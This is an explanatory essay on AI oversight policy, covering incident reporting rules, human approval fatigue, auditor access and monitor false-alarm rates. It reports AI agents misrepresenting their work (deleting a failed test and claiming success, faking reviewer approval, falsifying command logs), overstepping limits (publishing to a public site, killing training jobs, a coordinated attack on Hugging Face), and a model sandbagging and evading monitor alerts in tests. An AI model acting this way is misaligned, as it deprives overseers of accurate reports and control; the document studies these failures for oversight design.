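SB 53 grew out of a failed attempt at stricter regulation. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended "trust, but verify", meaning that companies design their own precautions and public bodies check them. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

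A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When Wiener presented the bill in July 2025, the examples of critical incidents included major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The definition in the final law is narrower than those examples suggest. It covers:

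- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

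The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably falls outside this list. If it had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But it would have gone to an office in California. The law lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the US federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports of serious harm within their own borders. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours.

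In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act applies this label to the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

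The voluntary Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for companies that sign it, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Kwon and Casper point out that the duty to report covers a model's whole life, including the period before any release.

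In both places, therefore, a company has no deadline to meet until it notices an incident. Neither law's deadline would have shortened OpenAI's 54 days or Anthropic's seven months. Companies also have a reason to search their records less carefully, because a careful search will find more to report. To remove that incentive, lawmakers would have to pair the reporting deadline with a duty to monitor.

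### Measuring research from inside the company

Incident reports give officials little idea of how a company normally works. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures meant to show this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company measured how much of its AI research is done by AI, how it divides its compute, and how well its agents are overseen. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) connected the release to chief executive Dario Amodei's call days earlier for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Such an agreement would need some way to tell whether research had slowed.

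IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's contribution on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration with AI or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

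This is better evidence than the company had offered before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The new index does track partial automation, but Claude is rating work done by Claude, and a rise in Claude's share of tasks does not show how much the research has sped up.

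During one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. In research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are conservative. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training frontier models, so a low share does not necessarily mean little effort.

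Anthropic calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can compare the hours a company reports with the number of chips it has, and any large gap needs an explanation. Checking whether the company has labelled those hours correctly is harder. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and its purpose, and publish the totals. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%.

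METR has since made an outside assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, using staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

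Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state where they depended on redacted material. It also noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts cannot examine the evidence and argue for a different interpretation.

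## When a human overseer has real control

Companies and lawmakers often try to control an AI system by relying on a "human in the loop", a person who approves the system's actions or can reverse them. Whether that person provides oversight depends on what they can notice and change.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and machinery. According to an online edition of *Article 14*, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and on 2 August 2028 for the Annex I group.

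The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people assigned to oversee a system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
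- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 mainly governs what a system allows its overseers to do. A provider can supply a stop button and a clear manual to an organisation whose staff work through their queue without supervising the system. Another article of the Act partly covers this by requiring the organisation using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, still find Article 14's list of five abilities uneven. A stop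 button is a concrete requirement, while "properly understand" is very vague. The list names only one of many psychological biases and does not mention understanding the system's inputs. Because the measures depend on circumstances and the Act does not define "effective", courts will have to decide case by case whether oversight was effective.

Many AI agents will fall outside the article. It covers an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that edits software for a web shop, even if that agent could do a lot of damage.

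### Three hundred approvals an hour

Sterz and colleagues propose that human oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. How much of each the overseer needs depends on the setting. A reviewer who had to approve or refuse 300 agent actions an hour, for example, would have 12 seconds for each.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer has it if the agent waits for an answer and obeys a refusal. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. Refusing one command may not be enough if the agent has another way to the same end, because the reviewer has to recognise the next attempt too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026,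 describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and choose an action that would avert it. A reviewer can read a short command in twelve seconds, but the command may not contain the information that matters. For example, one common command returns a software project to its last saved version. This destroys any unsaved work, and the command doesn't show whether there is any. Anthropic now shows its automated reviewer the state of the project before such a command runs. A human reviewer would have to look up that information 300 times an hour.

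Overseers take a risk when they rely on an agent's own account of its work instead of checking the work itself. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted.

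Self-control covers the ability to keep paying attention and to act on a decision. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Greater reliability makes the problem worse, because it becomes reasonable to attend to something else, and people grow careless after a long run without accidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue. As of its publication in March, users were approving 93% of the permission prompts from the coding agent Claude Code.

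An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk while giving other interests their proper weight. The reviewer may start with good intentions but lose them once the employer counts approvals per hour. Accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. Article 14 barely addresses intentions, though the Act's fines give organisations some reason to care about them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. It also accepts that designers may be unable to stop people who have conflicting interests.

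At this pace, the reviewer may well have the power and the will to stop a dangerous action but lack the knowledge and attention to recognise it. This also affects who is to blame. In Sterz and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A well-meaning reviewer who had no chance to understand what they approved is not an effective overseer and, by this account, is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm.

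### How many people stopped a dangerous command

Anthropic tested approval fatigue in a trial with 1,053 paid software developers. In each session, an AI agent repeatedly asked the developer for permission to act. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The developers did not know that this was the point of the study, and only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after developers had seen more than 50 prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

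The result suggests that permission prompts are a weak safeguard, though the setting may have exaggerated the problem. The developers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would not destroy their own files, and some might have been more careful at work. But at work the prompts continue for months. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall after 50 prompts, because that fall occurred among people in the same conditions and is consistent with fatigue.

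The comparison with the classifier deserves more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to support making it the default. Anthropic also did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still miss 11% of the dangerous actions.

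Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People may judge better when they see a whole task than when they see only parts of it. The figures do not prove this, since a user can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing. A trial with dangerous steps hidden in plans would be a better test.

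### Can a human reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, examined 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm (Green 2021). The argument starts with an assumption behind such policies, that people can do the oversight they are assigned.

Green next argues that the evidence does not support this assumption. People trust the system too much and accept wrong outputs, or overrule correct ones because they are too sure of their own judgment. Training them and showing them the system's confidence do not consistently help. The arrangement is also odd, since organisations often adopt an algorithm because it is supposed to decide better than people, and then appoint people to correct it. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm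 oversight* (2025), Green adds that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on whether human oversight works as mixed. They cite studies in which people did catch a system's errors, and designs that seem to help. In one design, the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. Another design has people form a judgment before they see the system's output, which partly protects them from being swayed by it, although they like the system less. These findings count against the claim that human oversight cannot work, but they give little support to a policy that merely requires a human to be present.

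Green then argues that ineffective oversight legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to the official who has the final word instead of having to defend a controversial algorithm. The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would have done without that official. If it would have dropped the algorithm, the oversight requirement has helped to cause the harm. But even a reviewer who catches only one error in seven prevents some harm if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway.

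The last premise is about blame. Green argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, an overworked reviewer has a moral defence, and responsibility can fall on the organisation that set the pace. But they warn against treating their account as a model for the law, so a company may still find it convenient to blame the person who clicked "approve".

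Green concludes that governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the case through a democratic process. Anthropic's trial suggests that such evidence is not especially hard to gather. The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to AI companies, because they do not answer to voters for the tools their engineers use.

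Green's position is closer to that of Sterz and colleagues than the dispute suggests. Green would allow human oversight where evidence supports it, and Sterz and colleagues warn against writing it into law without a clear idea of what makes it effective. They differ mostly over how much they expect better design to help.

### When agents outpace their reviewers

An agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them, so many users have stopped approving each one. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage data posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often. They seem to be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving its commands in advance, which can work well if they are watching and any damage happens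 slowly.

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand groups of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person reading the log would probably have learned about them afterwards, too late to prevent the damage.

Since 14 August 2026, this classifier has been on by default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans. People keep some control by setting rules in advance. For example, an organisation can list actions that the classifier must always refuse, even when a user asks for them. This gives people time to think about the decision, but they have to foresee the danger when they write the rule. Willison describes an agent that downloads and runs a malicious software package as part of an ordinary test, using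 a command that looks routine. Willison would keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which leaves fewer dangers for people to spot.

AI is also taking over some of the slower review. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites an analysis in which this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The check is a clear gain when added to human review, but if it replaced human review, people would depend on one AI system's report about another. Zhang found agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a person would need to see the approval itself.

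The arrangement could also become less dependable as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even though 86% of people in one trial approved a dangerous command. The advice can still make sense, because a person who reviews three important changes a day can give each one more attention than a person who answers 300 prompts an hour. But it is hard to decide which three changes to show the reviewer, and if an AI system chooses them, the reviewer never sees the ones it wrongly leaves out.

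### Measuring whether oversight works

The oversight measure in Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development covers the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Anthropic is measuring causal power and part of epistemic access. A company could do well on both even if its staff paid no attention or were reluctant to stop a run that a deadline depended on. The measure is also about Anthropic's own systems, so it may be of little use for judging agents that customers run or what an agent does after it reaches someone else's website.

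Approval rates don't measure how well reviewers catch dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer has an approval rate of 99.9%, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its trial, makes it possible to tell these reviewers apart. A company could test its own staff and automated reviewers the same way, and publish how many planted commands they stopped, how long that took and how many harmless actions they blocked.

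Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like this one. With that access, they could plant the test commands themselves, without telling the reviewers or their managers when.

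## What outside auditors are allowed to see

Outside evaluators need permission to work inside an AI company before they can plant a dangerous command there, and few have had it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Auditors' access determines which of a developer's claims they can check, so researchers sort access into grades.

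### Grades of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only query a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as adding a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. An auditor who can see these probabilities can calculate that a particular harmful answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance, without asking the same question thousands of times.

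White-box access is full access to the system. Auditors can see the model's weights and activations, as well as its gradients, which are numbers that show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and deployed the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Logs and interviews with staff also provide this kind of information.

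The table follows one worry, that a model could write malicious software, through these kinds of access.

| Access | A claim the auditor can test | A claim the auditor cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses a given list of requests for malware | No wording of the request would succeed |
| Partial: token probabilities | One particular harmful answer is very unlikely | Safety training removed the skill instead of hiding it |
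| Partial: fine-tuning | A little extra training does not bring the skill back | The company's probe detects when the model lies about the skill |
| White-box | The probe works as the company describes | The company kept malware out of the training data |
| Documents, data, logs and staff | The company kept malware out of the training data | The finished model cannot write malware |

The last row shows why documents cannot replace access to the model. A model might learn to write malware from ordinary programming text, even if the company filtered its data exactly as it claimed.

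The boundaries between grades are not settled. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and call it white-box only if the auditor can also change what the training rewards. A contract for "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what the auditor may do.

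### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues write that governments want audits to provide trustworthy assessments of harm. Querying a model can reveal failures, but it cannot prove that there are none, because the model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are especially hard to find this way because the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

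The results auditors do get can also mislead them. A filter may block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give, and an outsider cannot study the model and the filter separately. A developer who learns the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers.

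Casper and colleagues argue that white-box tools can find failures that queries miss. Gradients show an auditor how to change an input to push the model towards failure, which is faster than guessing. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, because a harmful internal state may be easier to find than the input that would produce it. As evidence, they cite several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which researchers developed using gradients on an open-source model and then tried on the closed ones. This supports the value of gradients, but it also shows that an auditor with black-box access can get some of the benefit by using another model's gradients.

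If a company trained its model on feedback from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor can learn from the company's records which biases to look for. The auditor can also use internal test reports to check whether managers responded to a known problem.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits need white-box and outside-the-box access where society wants a high level of scrutiny, and that every audit should disclose the access it had. The case for disclosure is very strong, because a clean result means little to readers who don't know what the auditor could have found. Whether white-box access is justified depends more on the claim being tested and on how well the tools work in practice. White-box methods do not guarantee that a model is safe, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

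*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it shows how the system would behave in practice, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion, since a demanding audit can need more than the minimum.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when deeper access is worth having. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories, and built an automated auditor to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups. When the auditor had enough computing capacity, collecting more of a classifier's answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap between groups is 1. Seeing more of the classifier's internals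 cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many it collected, while one that saw the internals improved. A company could therefore reasonably offer more queries instead of internals to an auditor checking for discrimination, but not to one who suspects it of faking answers. These classifiers were far simpler than a frontier model, so the numbers are unlikely to hold for one.

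### Theft, trade secrets, misuse and cost

The most serious objection to deeper access is that the weights could be stolen, but auditors can also learn secrets without obtaining the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let someone rebuild the weights. Black-box access carries risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people with ordinary access extracted training data and copied a model's abilities.

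Companies also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry trade secrets from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is a good reply where know-how is concerned, but a company may not be able to choose its auditors the way it chooses its employees.

An auditor could also misuse access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Even if the evaluator is honest, their notes on how to get past a safety filter would be valuable to criminals if the notes leaked.

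Supervising auditors takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate each contract from the beginning, and assigning a staff member to coordinate the work. They add that companies often agree to outside assessments when the law doesn't require them, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This is weak evidence, because the companies agreed to limited access on their own terms.

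### How to examine a model without taking it away

On-site review has the most practical experience behind it. The company and the auditor agree on the questions and sign confidentiality terms. The auditor then works on the company's premises, where the company can control what leaves the building. Before publication, the company checks the report for secrets. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities.

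An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what such a review can achieve. In July, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to fill gaps METR had pointed out.

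The terms let the researchers investigate seven agreed questions, but not OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one. However, METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

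Even with complete logs, METR would not have settled every question. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, though only on a small scale. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they had to rely on AI agents that often made mistakes.

Remote interfaces could give auditors white-box tools without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one design in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, and uses them to write and debug an analysis. The developer then runs this analysis on the real model, and the auditor receives the results. Somebody would have to settle disputes when the developer refuses a request because the results could reveal the weights. OpenAI has offered a simple remote interface through which customers can fine-tune GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues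 considered it an open research problem to build an interface flexible and secure enough for a rigorous audit.

Secure enclaves, the sealed computing environments that could also certify an audited version, would protect both sides' secrets. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and releases only the result they agreed to release. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer cannot prepare the model for the test questions because it never sees them. Charnock and colleagues report that the technology currently requires all parties to be online at the same time and is not yet practical enough for reliable use at scale.

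A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. After running the auditor's test, the developer would supply a proof that the outputs came from the committed model, and the auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights. Researchers have developed methods of this kind, but Charnock and colleagues say these also need to become more efficient for large computations.

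### The access evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, evaluators mostly tested models for a short time just before release. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. Some evaluations that year included longer access and the models' chains of thought. OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR had to take this largely on trust.

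The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for giving outside auditors earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. In September 2026 several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

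In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists asked that evaluators have full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising the work around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Developers and evaluators could then base their arguments about access on the evidence each claim requires.

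Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions. The company could still redact the evidence, as it did in METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

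OpenAI chose narrower projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, within agreed limits on access. The six will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

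OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. A project with a fixed scope can answer its own question well, but it is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include. Finding such problems is the main advantage of giving outsiders the access an employee has.

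### What the EU can require

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times what some evaluators received in 2025. The Code is much vaguer about access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes.

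Charnock and colleagues suggest what these phrases could mean. They match "best practice" with black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update. "The state of the art" would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with much stronger abilities. "More innovative" processes would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the result. This is their own reading, and a company could defend one that gives auditors less.

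Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. The office may discuss the matter with the provider before requesting access, and a provider that does not comply with the request can face a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may request every level of access that the provider's employees have. Each request must set a time limit and fit the aims of the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing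 Act*.

The Commission may also make a provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This addresses Casper and colleagues' concern about developers learning the test questions, but it also makes it harder for the provider to notice an evaluator copying something without permission. The regulation therefore requires outside experts to keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols, and lets the Commission dismiss those who do not.

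### Safe harbours for researchers without an invitation

Researchers who test public products on their own initiative work without the backing of a contract or a regulator. To find out whether a chatbot will write malware, a researcher has to ask for malware, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could close the account or take legal action, and that risk may deter some people. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own terms, to protect people who do such research in good faith.

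Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers and developers create safe harbours. A company can promise not to sue researchers, but that promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test affects. The recommendation covers only auditors and researchers who follow established best practices, and is meant to avoid a "liability gap". If a researcher ran the chatbot's malware on a hospital's network, blanket immunity could leave the hospital with nobody to sue.

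If protections for outside auditors require accreditation or a formal agreement with the developer, they will mostly benefit professional auditors, who already have contracts. Independent researchers would gain more from simple rules, such as using only their own accounts, leaving other people's data alone and reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it, though they would still have only black-box access.

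## How much an audit or a monitor can establish

Even an auditor with an employee's access has to generalise from samples, and people who run monitors have to rely on alerts that are sometimes wrong.

A monitor is effective if it detects the failures that matter, raises few enough false alarms for people to act on its alerts, keeps working as the system changes, and leads to a response. A detection rate measured on one kind of misbehaviour may not hold for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a test in which researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. Attacks are visible in the model's actions, and a monitor that could read the whole record caught every successful one. In another test, researchers told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly on purpose. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system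 caught almost none of these errors, which look much like honest mistakes.

A monitor can also detect a problem without anyone responding in time. OpenAI's system assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest. When researchers told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's internal services and hide what it was doing, it sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alert.

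### One hundred harmful sessions in ten million

False alarms are hardest to manage when real failures are rare. Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the harmless sessions, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts, and roughly 9% of all alerts would be real.

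The table shows how many reviewers the company would need if each alert took ten minutes to check and each reviewer worked eight hours a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 23 |

Many monitors give each session a score, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alert. With a higher threshold, a monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful sessions. If reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% cut detection from 95% to 60%, the company would need about 2,000 fewer reviewers but would miss another 35 harmful sessions a day. That tradeoff might be acceptable for minor damage to a user's files but not for attempts to steal a model's weights, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different harms.

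A company can also have a slower, more careful monitor check the alerts from a cheaper one. If the second monitor dismissed 99% of the 100,000 false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would receive about 1,000 false alerts and 86 true ones. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, because a second monitor that flags the same harmless sessions as the first will dismiss few false alerts.

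False-alarm rates as low as 0.01% are hard to achieve. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested AI models as monitors, asking them to decide whether an agent had done something its user should know about. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 88%, depending on the task and method. Each rate is based on only 50 harmless samples, and the judgments were difficult, so a monitor for obvious attacks might do much better. But even a 12% rate would produce 1.2 million false alerts a day in the example above.

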